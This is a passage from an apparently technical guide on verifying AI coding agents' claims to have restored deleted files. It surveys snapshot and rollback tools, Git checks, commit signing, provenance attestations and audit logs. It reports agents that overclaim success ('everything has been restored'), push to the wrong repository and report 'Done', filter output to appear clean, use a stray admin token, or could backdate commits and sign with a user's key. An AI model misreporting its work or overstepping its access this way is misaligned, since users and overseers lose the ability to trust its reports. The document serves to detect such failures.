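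Comparing restored files with the snapshot they came from shows only that the copying worked. A file that the snapshot never contained will be missing from both. In the invented example, a snapshot of the 980 tracked files would match a folder restored from it, even though the other 20 files were missing. Comparing the restored folder with a manifest made from the original folder would reveal the missing files. It therefore makes sense to hash the original files when making the snapshot, rather than hash the snapshot afterwards.

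### Three recovery boundaries

The *recovery boundary* is the part of the state that a snapshot saves and a rollback can therefore restore. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents' work and found three kinds of boundary.

Some systems save only the agent framework's own records, such as the conversation and the list of finished steps. One example is LangGraph, a library for building agents as a network of connected steps. When a developer resumes a LangGraph agent from an earlier point, the agent reruns all the later steps, including their tool calls. Files that the agent deleted stay deleted, and a payment may go out twice.

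Coding agents more often save the workspace, meaning the project's files. Many use a *shadow Git repository*, a second version history that doesn't change the project's own history. These snapshots generally exclude running programs and files outside the workspace.

The third boundary covers the whole machine. E2B, a company that runs agents on isolated machines in the cloud, saves a machine's files and memory, including its running programs, in a snapshot. A restore starts a new machine from that snapshot. If the damaged machine is still running, a user can compare it with the new one before shutting it down.

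| Product | Boundary | What a restore brings back | When the product makes a snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework records | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After each round of steps, if the developer turns this on |
| Cline | Workspace | Project files, the task history, or both | After file edits and terminal commands |
| Claude Code | Workspace | Files changed by its editing tools, the conversation, or both | Before each user prompt |
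| Gemini CLI | Workspace | Project files and the conversation | Before a file-editing tool runs, if the user turns this on |
| E2B | Whole machine | Files, memory and running programs | When the developer's program requests it |

Products with the same type of boundary can still differ a lot. According to Wu and colleagues, Cline saves the complete state of the workspace, including files that the user's Git repository doesn't track. If that includes ignored files, Cline could restore all 1,000 files in the invented example. Claude Code could not, for reasons explained below.

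A few products also capture state outside the workspace. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists connected databases among the things a checkpoint captures. But none of the three boundaries includes the outside world, so a rollback can't undo an email the agent sent.

Restoring only part of the state can also mislead the agent. In Cline, a user can return the files to an earlier point and keep the current task history. The history may then contain a real test result that came from the newer files and no longer applies to the files on disk.

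Some products don't take snapshots unless the user enables them. Google's *Checkpointing* describes the feature as disabled by default in Gemini CLI. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that it is also off by default in the agent Hermes, because most users never roll anything back and the snapshots take up a lot of storage over time. A user who first learns of the feature after a deletion therefore has no snapshot to restore.

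### Gaps in the undo features of Claude Code and Cursor

Claude Code's rewind command covers only changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, the command does not track files changed by shell commands, which agents usually use to delete or move things. If the agent in the invented example had deleted the folder with a shell command without first editing any files, the rewind menu would not offer to restore the code.

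The outcome is less predictable when an agent has changed files in the same project with both an editing tool and shell commands. According to a separate Anthropic page for developers building their own agents on Claude Code, a rewind doesn't undo a shell command's changes to a file unless an editing tool had also modified that file in the main conversation. Suppose the agent edits 12 files with its editing tool, then runs a faulty shell command that overwrites 40 files, including those 12. A rewind could restore the 12 and leave the other 28 damaged. An agent or user who then checked only the 12 edited files would find no damage.

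The documentation lists other exclusions. A rewind doesn't undo most edits by subagents. It normally doesn't undo edits made by the user or another session either, except in files that the current session also changed. It skips symbolic links and hard links (second names for the same file) and shows a warning with the number of skipped files. Before version 2.1.216, a rewind wrote and deleted through these links, so it could change files in places the user didn't expect.

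Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, has a similar gap for shell commands. Its documentation also warns that if a user edits a file by hand or runs a formatter on it after Kiro saves it, returning to the checkpoint erases those changes.

Cursor's documentation says that the tool saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of all modified files, on the user's machine before significant changes. It does not specify whether checkpoints include changes made by shell commands. Cursor advises users to use checkpoints only to undo the agent's changes and to use Git for anything permanent. An older Cursor page adds that checkpoints don't track manual edits and that Cursor deletes checkpoints automatically.

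In *Agent wipes files; not recoverable through Agent Checkpoints*, a September 2025 thread on Cursor's user forum, a user described an agent that emptied a file. The change did not appear in the chat, and the "Restore Checkpoint" button did not reverse it, so the user had to recover the file from Git. The user thought this was a rare random error, but a second user in the thread had repeatedly seen an agent erase a project's main file while working on it. Neither user established the cause, and both were using versions of Cursor that are now more than a year old.

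*Lost dozens of files* describes a worse result, in which the rollback itself caused the loss. An agent had used a command to move a project's code to another folder. When the user restored a checkpoint, Cursor deleted the files from the new folder but did not put them back in the old one. This would happen if Cursor treated the moved files as new and had no record of their removal from the old folder, but the report doesn't confirm that explanation.

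The restore button sometimes fails. A reply in *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly* says that a known bug can make the chat look reverted while the files stay modified. In *Revert changes not actually reverting*, about a version from May 2026, Cursor confirmed that its revert button was failing to restore files for some users. Cursor's cloud agents have no restore button, which a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option* describes as intentional. A restored conversation therefore doesn't show that the files were restored, so a user should check the files on disk after every rollback.

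### YoloFS

YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built for Linux, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. When the agent opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store, and the agent works on the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place. The agent sees the changed version of the folder in later commands, so it can continue working as normal. The agent can't commit its changes. At the end, the user reviews them and either commits them, which applies them to the real files, or discards them.

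YoloFS works at the level of files, so it tracks changes whether the agent made them with an editing tool, a shell command or a script that called another script. It takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, whereas a ZFS rollback discards them along with the evidence of what happened.

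The researchers tested this with 11 small projects, each containing a routine command with hidden destructive effects. For example, a formatting script also deleted documentation, and a code style checker also deleted source files. In some projects the agent could have read the script in advance, while in others the damage came from a compiled program without source code. The agent was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no special instruction to look for damage.

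With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the formatting task, it saw from the list of changes that two documents had disappeared, went back to the previous snapshot and only then read the script. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user first in the other.

In the other three tasks, the agent noticed the changes but accepted them as part of the job. One script copied the source code to a release folder and then deleted the original, which the agent considered normal for a release. Another replaced the user's settings with standard ones, and the agent judged them "safe and expected". The real files were still intact in all three cases because nobody had committed the changes, but the user would have had to spot the problem in the review.

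This is encouraging, but the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion stood out. In a real project, one command can change thousands of files, and both the agent and the user may skim the list of changes. The test also introduced this list and the ability to undo changes together, so it can't show which mattered more. An agent with ordinary Git might do nearly as well if the harness showed it the changes after every command.

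YoloFS keeps the original files on disk until the user commits the agent's changes. If the agent reports that it has restored everything, the user can compare its version with the originals, or discard the changes without relying on the report. This doesn't protect remote services or secrets that the agent has already read. For secrets, YoloFS can ask the user for permission before the agent opens a file.

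### Planarian

Planarian, the system by Guo and colleagues, also covers changes in remote services. Suppose an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report about the corrections. Rolling back the local files would remove the report but leave the corrections in place. Planarian therefore takes a snapshot of the container using CRIU and ZFS, and also keeps a list of compensating actions that can reverse the agent's changes to the database.

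The agent's database commands go through an intermediary program. Before running a command, the program saves the rows that the command will affect. It then runs the command and records which rows the command added or changed. All three steps form a single transaction, so the database carries out either all of them or none. For a rollback, the program undoes the changes from latest to earliest, restoring deleted or altered rows and removing added ones. It rejects any command it can't reverse.

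The method assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague corrects a customer's address after the agent has changed it, a rollback could overwrite the correction with the old address. The current version also supports only databases. To cover email or payments, a developer would have to write compensating actions for each service, where that is possible.

The tests mostly measured speed. Planarian added 3% to the completion time on 50 database tasks, with a snapshot after every request and a rollback of both the container and the database. It added 1% on nine system administration tasks, compared with 20% for a method that saved everything each time. In a version of the game *Mario*, an agent that could return to earlier points scored 15 times as high as one that could not.

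An overhead of 1% to 3% is low enough to allow a snapshot after every tool call, which removes one of the main reasons for leaving snapshots off. The design also gives good reason to expect accurate restoration, but the published results don't include a comparison of the restored files and rows with the originals. The evidence is indirect, because an agent can finish a task or score well in a game even if a rollback lost something the agent didn't need.

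### AgentRewind

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the mismatch between an agent's memory and its files. The system records the agent's context and workspace each time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point and write itself a note about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores both the context and the files to that point and adds the note.

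The researchers tested it on 82 engineering tasks they had adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task had 5 to 12 requirements. After every attempt, a program reported the first requirement the agent had not met, and a run ended if the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row. The results below are for GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Restart from the beginning, with information about earlier attempts | 78.0% |
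| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind, files not restored | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind, context not restored | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind, no note | 51.2% |

Restoring the agent's context without the files was worse than not rewinding. The context then describes the project as it was at the earlier point, while the disk still contains everything the agent did afterwards. The agent could easily report in good faith that a file is in its original state, because its context has no record of the change.

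One task shows that replacement files can behave like the originals without having the same contents. The agent had to repair Astropy, a library for astronomers, and keep six deliberately faulty test files unchanged. Without AgentRewind, it ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. It later made new faulty files, which the library rejected as it had the originals. A check of the library's behaviour would have passed, but the files' contents did not match the originals, and the run failed. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, but went back to the point before it and kept the original files.

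The size of the improvement probably depends on the tasks. Many of them involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, such as overwriting a source file, so rewinding is especially useful. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark by other researchers, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%. The agents also had a reliable program for detecting problems, which a user who has lost files usually lacks.

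AgentRewind restores only the workspace, and not all of it. It leaves out Git's own data and files that typically hold passwords, such as `.env`, and it deletes caches during a restore. There are good reasons not to copy passwords into a snapshot, but these gaps mean AgentRewind would probably not bring back all 19 ignored files in the invented example.

### Why a snapshot may be missing or useless

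A snapshot on the same disk as the original can disappear with it. At PocketOS, deleting the storage volume also removed access to its backups. Copy-on-write snapshots always carry this risk because they share blocks with the live files, so a failed disk destroys both. Gemini CLI and Hermes keep their shadow repositories in the user's home folder, which protects them if the agent deletes the project but not if it deletes the home folder. In one report collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" erased the user's home folder instead, because the command line treats "~" as shorthand for that folder.

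A copy on another disk or machine is safer, provided the agent can't delete it, for example with a password available in its session. Many backup services let an administrator set a period during which nobody can delete a backup, which protects the copy even if the agent finds such a password by accident.

Snapshots also expire. Anthropic states that Claude Code keeps file snapshots for a session's 100 most recent checkpoints and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one, unless the user changes the setting. Hermes keeps 20 per project by default and skips files larger than 10 megabytes, according to Wu and colleagues. These limits are reasonable for a mistake the user notices at once. But if an agent empties a rarely used file and the user discovers it six weeks later, the only snapshots left may contain the empty file. An agent that restores the newest of them can correctly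 report that the rollback succeeded even though the file is still empty.

The hardest faults to notice are in backups that nobody has tried to restore. The backup program may have skipped a folder it had no permission to read, or the only copy of the key to an encrypted backup may be on the machine that failed. In either case, a nightly backup job can report success for months. Hashing the stored backup doesn't reveal these faults, because it shows only whether the backup has changed since the program wrote it.

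### Testing a backup before it is needed

In a *test restore*, someone restores a backup to a separate location while the original is still intact, then compares the two. This is the strongest check available before any damage occurs, because it tests the whole recovery process and any differences from the original can be found. After a deletion, the user may have only the backup and no way to tell what is missing from it.

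For a project like the one in the invented example, a test restore could go as follows:

1. Make a manifest of the folder and a fresh backup at the same time, with all programs that write to the folder stopped.
2. Restore the backup to an empty folder on another machine, using only what would be available if the first machine were gone.
3. Compare the restored files with the manifest, and the database with an ordered export of its rows.
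4. Start the application there and try its main functions.
5. Write down what was missing and how long the restore took.

The second step reveals whether a key has been lost or a password forgotten. Before the fourth step, the user should block the test machine's access to outside services, because the restored application may otherwise send reminders to real customers or charge their cards a second time.

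If the user had run this test a week before the deletion, using the server's copy of the Git history, the comparison would have listed 20 missing files, and the user could have added them to a proper backup. The test would also have shown that the old database backup lacked recent rows.

A successful test applies only to the backup tested. A new folder, a changed password or an update to the backup program can break the next backup, so organizations repeat the test on a schedule. Each test takes time and a spare machine, and fully comparing a very large database may be impractical. In that case, a user can restore everything but compare only some of the tables, which still shows that the backup is readable and roughly complete.

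Restoring to a separate place is also a good precaution after an agent has done damage. The user keeps the damaged folder as it is, restores the snapshot next to it and compares the two. Files that exist only in the snapshot may need to be copied back, and files that exist only in the damaged folder may be a colleague's new work. If the snapshot is old or incomplete, the restore has overwritten nothing, and the user can try another one.

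## Version control as a record of what was restored

Most software projects already have partial snapshots because their developers record versions in Git. Git identifies each version by a hash, so a user can check restored files against an earlier version without having made a manifest. The check covers only the files that Git tracks, and an agent that can write to the repository can also change its history.

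### How Git names files, folders and versions

Git's documentation describes a repository as a collection of objects, each with an ID that is a hash of its type and contents. Checking a restoration involves three types of object:

- A *blob* holds the contents of one file.
- A *tree* represents one folder. It lists the name, type and ID of each item in the folder, including any folders inside it.
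- A *commit* is one recorded version of the project. It holds the ID of the top folder's tree, the IDs of the commits just before it, the names of an author and a committer, two dates and a message.

If one character changes in a file, the file gets a new blob ID. Every folder above it then gets a new tree ID, and the next commit records the new top-level tree. A commit ID therefore fixes the contents of every tracked file, like the root of a Merkle tree. It also fixes the commit's history, because each commit includes the IDs of its predecessors. In the invented example, a user who wrote down the latest commit ID before the session has a baseline for all 980 tracked files. The ID is a 40-character SHA-1 hash, which is good enough to detect accidental damage.

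Tree IDs are useful when an agent undoes a mistake by making a new commit. The new commit always has a different ID from the original because its date and predecessors differ, but the two commits have the same tree ID if the agent restored every tracked file exactly. A user can print any commit's tree ID with `git rev-parse`, and comparing two takes seconds even in a very large project.

### Why a clean status proves little

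An agent will often run `git status` to support a claim that it restored files. According to Git's manual, this command compares the files on disk with the *index*, a list of the files that will go into the next commit. It also compares the index with the latest commit, and lists any files that Git neither tracks nor ignores. A clean result means that the tracked files on disk match the latest commit, which will contain the damage if the agent has committed it.

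Suppose the agent in the invented example had rewritten three tracked source files from memory and committed them with the message "Restore project files". `git status` would show a clean working tree, but the user could find the three files by running `git diff` with the commit ID from before the session. This command compares the files on disk with that older version.

A clean status is still useful together with the tree ID. If the latest commit has the same tree ID as the baseline and the files on disk match that commit, the tracked files match the baseline.

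Some Git settings can hide changes from `git status`. If a developer marks a tracked file as "assume unchanged", Git stops checking it for changes. The "skip-worktree" mark makes Git treat a missing file as unchanged. Developers can also tell Git to ignore differences in the executable permission on systems where it is unreliable. An agent has little reason to use these settings, but a developer may have used one years ago to keep private edits to a shared settings file. The command `git ls-files -v` shows which files have either mark.

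### What the other commands show

| Command | What it checks | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `git status` | Tracked files on disk against the latest commit | Whether the latest commit contains the damage |
| `git status --ignored` | The same, and lists the ignored files on disk | Whether those files are correct, and whether others are missing |
| `git diff` with an earlier commit ID | Tracked files on disk against that commit | The condition of everything Git doesn't track |
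| `git fsck` | Whether the stored objects are complete and match their hashes | Whether the files on disk are correct |
| `git reflog` | Where each branch has recently pointed in this copy | Changes that nobody committed |
| `git fetch`, then `git diff` with the server's branch | Tracked files on disk against the server's copy | Work that nobody sent to the server |

According to Git's manual, `git fsck` looks for missing or corrupt objects in the repository's own store. It doesn't check whether the project's files have the right contents. If an agent empties a source file and commits the result, the check still passes because the empty file is a valid object. The faster `--connectivity-only` option doesn't read blobs, so it misses corrupt file contents.

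`git fsck` can also find lost work. Git creates a blob when a developer adds a file to the index, even if they never commit it. If an agent later overwrites the file, the blob usually stays in the store for a while with nothing pointing to it, and `git fsck --lost-found` writes its contents to a folder. The file's name is lost because Git stores names only in trees and the index. An agent that calls uncommitted work unrecoverable may be wrong if the developer had added the file to the index.

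Git's reference log, or *reflog*, lists the commits that a branch used to point to. If an agent has moved a branch back to an older version and commits seem to have disappeared, the user can use the log to return to one of them. By default, Git removes entries after 90 days, or after 30 days if the commit is no longer in the branch's history. The log is only moderately good evidence of what the agent did, because anyone with access to the repository can delete or add entries with ordinary Git commands. It also doesn't record an agent overwriting a file that was never committed.

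In the invented example, the agent deleted the reflog along with the folder, because Git keeps its data inside the project. Downloading the project again from the server starts a new, nearly empty log and doesn't bring back branches the user never sent to the server or changes set aside with `git stash`. All 980 files could therefore match the last commit even if a week of work on a private branch was gone.

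Users can also misread Git's messages about the server. `git status` checks whether a branch is up to date by comparing it with a local record of the server's last known state, so the user has to run `git fetch` first to update that record.

### What Git does not record

Running `git diff` against the old commit would confirm that the 980 tracked files in the invented example match it. The 19 ignored files were never in any commit, so Git has nothing to compare them with. Running `git status --ignored` would list the four guessed settings files but not the 15 missing ones, because the command lists only ignored files that exist. The database would appear as an untracked file, as it did before the deletion, with no sign that 50 rows are missing.

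A user who had saved this list before the session could compare the two lists and find the 15 missing names. By default, Git can show an ignored folder as a single line, so the user would need `--untracked-files=all` to see the files inside it. Even then, the lists would not show that the four remaining files have the wrong contents.

Git also leaves out some things a user might expect it to restore. It doesn't record empty folders, because the index is a list of files. A program that expects an empty `logs` folder may therefore fail to start even if Git shows no differences after a restoration. Git records whether a file is executable, but not its owner, its other permissions or the time it was last changed. When one project is nested inside another, the outer repository stores only a commit ID for the inner project, whose files have to come from elsewhere.

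A developer can put an SQLite file in Git, but Git records the database only as it was at each commit. Larger databases usually keep their data outside the project folder, and Git has no record of payments, emails or settings at a cloud provider.

Commit history doesn't record changes made between commits either. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, studied a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote over 25 sessions and 210 commits. In 14.3% of the cases in which Claude generated code, it made an error that the tests caught before any commit. Leith could find these errors only in the session transcripts. Similarly, if an agent deletes a file and rewrites it before the next commit, the history may show a modified file but not the deletion.

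### Names and dates in a commit

A checker may use a commit to find a file's *provenance*, meaning who changed it and when, but Git takes the author, the committer and both dates from whoever makes the commit and doesn't verify them. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) describes how easily an attacker can exploit this. The attacker copies a developer's name and email address from a public project, enters them in Git's settings and makes a commit, which GitHub then links to the developer's profile. In 2021, attackers used developers' names this way to add malicious commits to the source code of the programming language PHP.

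An agent on a user's machine normally commits under the user's name, so the history can be misleading about who made a change even if the agent had no bad intentions. False dates are less likely but would be more harmful to a restoration check. If an agent committed files whose contents it had guessed and gave the commit last week's date, the history would seem to contain a version from before the damage. A commit ID that the user wrote down before the damage is much better evidence than a date in the log.

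### What a signature adds

A developer can sign a commit with a private key. The signature covers everything in the commit, including the tree ID and the IDs of its parent commits, so changing the files or the earlier history would invalidate the signature. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* says the site marks a commit "Verified" if the signature can be verified with a key on the user's account.

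Few developers sign their commits. Sharma and Kancherla examined five years of commits in 60 popular repositories, excluding those by bots and those made on GitHub's website. About 10% of the commits were verified, from 2.6% in machine learning projects to 28% in security projects. The data end in about April 2025, before coding agents wrote a large share of commits.

A signature shows that someone with access to the key signed this exact commit, but not who wrote the files or whether they are correct. Many developers keep their key unlocked during the workday so Git can sign automatically. An agent on the same machine can then sign too, and its commits get the same badge as the user's. A hardware key that requires a touch for each signature prevents this, as long as the user doesn't touch it out of habit.

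A cleaner solution is to give the agent its own account and key. GitHub can mark a bot's commits as verified, but only if the bot doesn't change the author and committer fields, so a commit the bot makes under a person's name won't be marked as verified.

GitHub also stores the time it first verified each signature, in a record that nobody can edit. The commit must have existed by then, whatever date it carries. If GitHub verified a commit on Monday and the agent deleted the folder on Tuesday, the commit can't contain guesses the agent made afterward. However, the "Verified" badge remains even if the owner later revokes the key, so a commit signed with a stolen key keeps its badge if GitHub checked it before anyone discovered the theft.

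### Labels on agent-written code

Many agents label their commits, most often with a co-author line at the end of the commit message, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) also describes agents that appear as the main author or add a line such as "Generated by: Claude", and notes that some agents don't identify themselves.

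These labels are now common. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted 7.8 million commits with Claude's co-author line in 13 months, from 185,517 authors. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (*Agent or Human?*, 2026) found labels from five coding agents on about 6% of commits to 1,226 established open-source projects between June 2025 and August 2026. Claude Code accounted for most of them, and its share of all commits grew from under 1% in mid-2025 to about 11% in August 2026.

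The true share is higher, because users can remove the labels. Claude Code lets them replace its co-author line with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its line off. Language models made all 2,778 commits in the repository behind *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), but only 28.4% carried any sign of an agent. In the early stages, the agents used the Git identity already set up on each developer's machine.

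The most recent commit without a label may well be the agent's work, so a user who goes back to it may not get the last version from before the agent touched the file.

Guessing from a commit's content whether an agent made it is unreliable. Horikawa and colleagues removed the labels and trained programs to recognize agents' commits. The best program usually ranked an agent's commit above a human's, largely because agents write longer messages. Claude Code's typical message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people. But when agent commits appeared at their real frequency, only a third of the commits the program picked had an agent's label in the original data. Some of the others may have been unlabelled agent commits, so the true share may be somewhat higher. The researchers recommend that agents record their involvement in signed data at the time of the commit, in a form that survives when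 developers combine several commits into one.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for more detailed records. For each range of lines in a file, a record can give the type of author (human, AI, mixed or unknown), the model and a link to the conversation that produced the lines. The link is probably the most useful part for checking a restoration, because it could lead the user to the session in which an agent rewrote a file. The format has no label for restored content, so it can't show whether an agent copied a file from a backup or reconstructed it by guesswork.

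Agent Trace also doesn't specify where to store the records and has no field for a signature, so an agent that can edit the files may be able to edit the records too. Cursor published the format in January at version 0.1.0. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) rates the format as something for companies to assess and reports early interest from teams.

Two newer efforts cover the agent's session instead of its code. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format for conversations and tool calls. The Linux Foundation's TRACE, which is unrelated to Agent Trace, records how an AI system ran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software library in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same library many times, so the number of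 users is probably much smaller.

### Attestations for builds and source code

Software companies already use signed provenance for finished programs. When a build service compiles a program, it can hash the result and record the hash together with the source commit and the build instructions. It then signs the record, ideally with a key that the build job can't access. The signed record is called an *attestation*. Anyone with the program can hash it, compare the result with the hash in the attestation, and see which commit the program came from.

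In-toto is a common format for attestations. SLSA, a set of security levels for software production, builds on it. According to SignPath's *SLSA Attestations*, Google introduced SLSA in 2021 and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains it.

Suppose an agent deletes a published installer and rebuilds it. If the new file's hash matches the one in the original attestation, the agent has restored the same bytes. But many builds produce slightly different bytes each time, for example because they include the current date. For these builds, a new attestation can show only that the build service used the same source commit and instructions. That is good evidence of an equivalent program, but it doesn't meet the standard of restoring identical bytes.

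SLSA (2025) extended the scheme to source code in version 1.2. From the second of its four levels, the service that hosts the code must issue a record of each change to a protected branch, stating who made it and when. This record is stronger evidence than the names and dates in the commits, because the host writes it when the change happens and identifies people by their login. However, an agent that uses its user's login still appears as the user.

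The fourth level requires two trusted persons to agree to every change, and SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent's approval of its own repair doesn't count. An organization may exempt a "trusted robot", but only if no single party can influence the robot's identity or code. A language model that might follow instructions hidden in a file would have trouble meeting the intent of that condition.

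### Keeping a baseline the agent can't rewrite

Git's history is a reliable baseline only if the agent can't replace it. An agent can use a force push to point the server's branch to a different history. The old commits then no longer belong to any branch, and the server may eventually delete them.

A *protected branch* keeps earlier versions in the history. Starting at its second level, SLSA requires the host to accept a new commit on such a branch only if it builds on the current one, which in Git means blocking force pushes. An agent can still add a bad commit, but the earlier version keeps the same ID. SLSA also requires the host to stop anyone from moving or deleting tags, which are permanent names for particular commits. Before starting a session, a user could tag the current version `before-agent` and send the tag to the server.

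The protection depends on the agent's permissions. An agent with an administrator's access token may be able to turn it off or delete the whole repository. The agent at PocketOS found a powerful token in a file unrelated to its task. Agents also do much of their work on temporary branches, which are often unprotected.

A user with a protected copy could check a restoration as follows:

1. Before the session, commit all current work, send it to the protected branch and write down the commit ID somewhere the agent can't edit.
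2. After the agent reports a restoration, download that commit from the server into an empty folder, preferably on another machine.
3. Compare this folder with the restored one, using an ordinary file comparison program instead of Git.

The comparison program reads every file, so marks such as "assume unchanged" don't affect it. It may report false differences on Windows, where Git can convert line endings when it writes files to disk. In the invented example, it would find 980 matching files and list the database and the four guessed settings files as present only in the restored folder. The 15 missing settings files are in neither folder, so the result would not include them.

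## Audit logs and execution records

An *audit log* is a record of an agent's actions in time order, kept by something other than that agent. In the invented example, an audit log might show whether the agent ever tried to recover the 15 missing settings files, which Git can't show. It might also show where the agent got the outdated database. An audit log can help even without a baseline, because a user who doesn't know what a file contained can still look for any action that could have restored it.

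### Four records of one session

A user may find up to four accounts of what an agent did. People often call all of them "the log", but they come from different sources and leave out different things.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can alter it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | Usually the model | The model, as it writes | Whatever the model doesn't mention |
| The session transcript | The harness | Anyone who can edit the file, often including the agent | What happened inside a script, and sometimes subagents' work |
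| The operating system's record of files and processes | The system's core (the kernel) or a monitoring program attached to it | An administrator of the machine | The reason for an action, and changes on other machines |
| The outside service's log | The service | The service's staff | Everything on the user's machine |

The model doesn't always write the summary. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the records of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which a lead agent directs several others. In 26 of the runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

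The transcript is more useful because it contains the commands and their output, which OverclaimBench used to determine which files an agent had read. But if the agent runs `python cleanup.py`, the transcript contains that command and whatever the script printed, not a list of the files it deleted. A subagent's commands may be in a separate file, or the harness may keep only the subagent's summary.

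Transcripts can also have gaps that a reader can't see. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. One of them, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for one call, and saved neither the reply nor its own rejection. In tests with GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 transcripts looked complete but lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. The rejected calls presumably never ran, so these gaps hid no changes to files.

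The operating system can record what a script does. *AgentSight* (2025) describes a monitor that uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. It follows every process the agent starts, directly or through other processes, so it can detect a deletion made by a script that another script started. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a similar monitor that also traces data through a file to the next program that reads it. In principle, this could link a restored database to the backup it came from. This monitor doesn't record the user's instructions, so it can't distinguish a deletion the user asked for from a mistake.

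An outside service's log is the hardest for the agent to alter. If an agent says it downloaded the project again, the Git server's log should contain the download. However, the service identifies users by account, and an agent often uses its owner's account, so the log may not show which of them downloaded the project.

### Testing a restoration claim

A checker can test a claim against a log in four steps:

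1. Find the command or tool call that supposedly restored the data.
2. Check where it read the data from and where it wrote it.
3. Read its full output and its exit code, the number a command returns when it finishes. By convention, 0 means success.
4. Look for later writes to the same place.

Suppose the log for the invented example contains these entries, all from a Thursday afternoon:

| Time | Action | Result |
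|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | `rm -r project` | Exit code 0, no output |
| 14:05 | `git clone` from the server into `project` | Exit code 0 |
| 14:09 | File-editing tool creates four settings files | Tool reports success |
| 14:11 | `cp backups/app-monday.db project/app.db` | Exit code 0, no output |
| 14:12 | Agent reports that "everything has been restored" | |

Every action succeeded, but 20 files are missing or wrong. The log shows that the agent restored the database from a backup made on Monday, three days before the deletion. It wrote the text of the four settings files itself instead of copying it, and it did nothing about the other 15 files.

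An exit code of 0 means only that the program detected no error. A copy command can return 0 after copying an older version of a file than the user wanted. If an agent pipes the output of a restore command through a second command to shorten it, most Unix shells return the second command's exit code by default, so a failed restore can also end with 0. Some programs don't follow the convention that only 0 means success. Windows' robocopy, for example, returns 1 after copying files successfully.

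In real sessions, many commands run successfully but don't achieve what the agent reported. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The code ran, but it discarded every SQL command because each block of commands began with a comment. An agent that rebuilt a database from an SQL file could fail the same way.

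In another case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and wrote "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. A third agent reported that a new fix was live and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version. The second step of the test above would catch both errors, because the checker compares the target in the log with the one in the claim.

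The output in a log may be incomplete too. One agent filtered a code checker's output to keep only lines containing "Checked", saw "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported that everything was clean. A later run found a formatting error and showed that the checker can print the same line even when it has found problems.

The fourth step matters because a correct restoration may not last. An agent might restore a database and then run tests that reset it. A syncing service might also overwrite a restored file, which won't appear in the transcript or in AgentSight's record, because that record contains only events from the agent and the processes it started.

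### When the log contains no restoring action

If a log is complete and contains nothing that could have restored the files, the agent's claim that it restored them is almost certainly false. The checker has to look for any write to the right place, not just commands with "restore" in their name, because an agent can bring files back with an editing tool, a script, a subagent or a request to a cloud service. If the files are back anyway, something else restored them, such as the user or a syncing service, and the agent is taking credit for it.

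The operating system's record is best for this check because it covers all these methods except the cloud request. It would also have shown that the "reverted" message from Cline's editing tool was false, because it would have contained the write that emptied the file and no later write to it.

A missing entry proves little if the log is incomplete. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) allows an auditor to treat a missing entry as a violation only if the record that should contain it is complete for the period in question. If a server lost an hour of its log in a migration, the auditor should call the claim undecidable and name the record that would have settled it. The lost hour is a separate fault in record-keeping.

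A broad claim is also easier to refute than to support. A single missing settings file refutes "everything has been restored", but supporting that claim requires evidence about all 1,000 files. A log alone rarely provides that evidence, so a checker who finds a plausible restore command still has to compare the files with a baseline.

### Making changes to a log detectable

Someone who can edit a log can make a failed restoration look successful. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable. Take a log with three entries from the example: the deletion (*e*₁), the download from the server (*e*₂) and the copy of Monday's backup (*e*₃). With *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining, the logging program computes

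*h*₁ = *H*("GENESIS" ‖ *e*₁)

*h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂)

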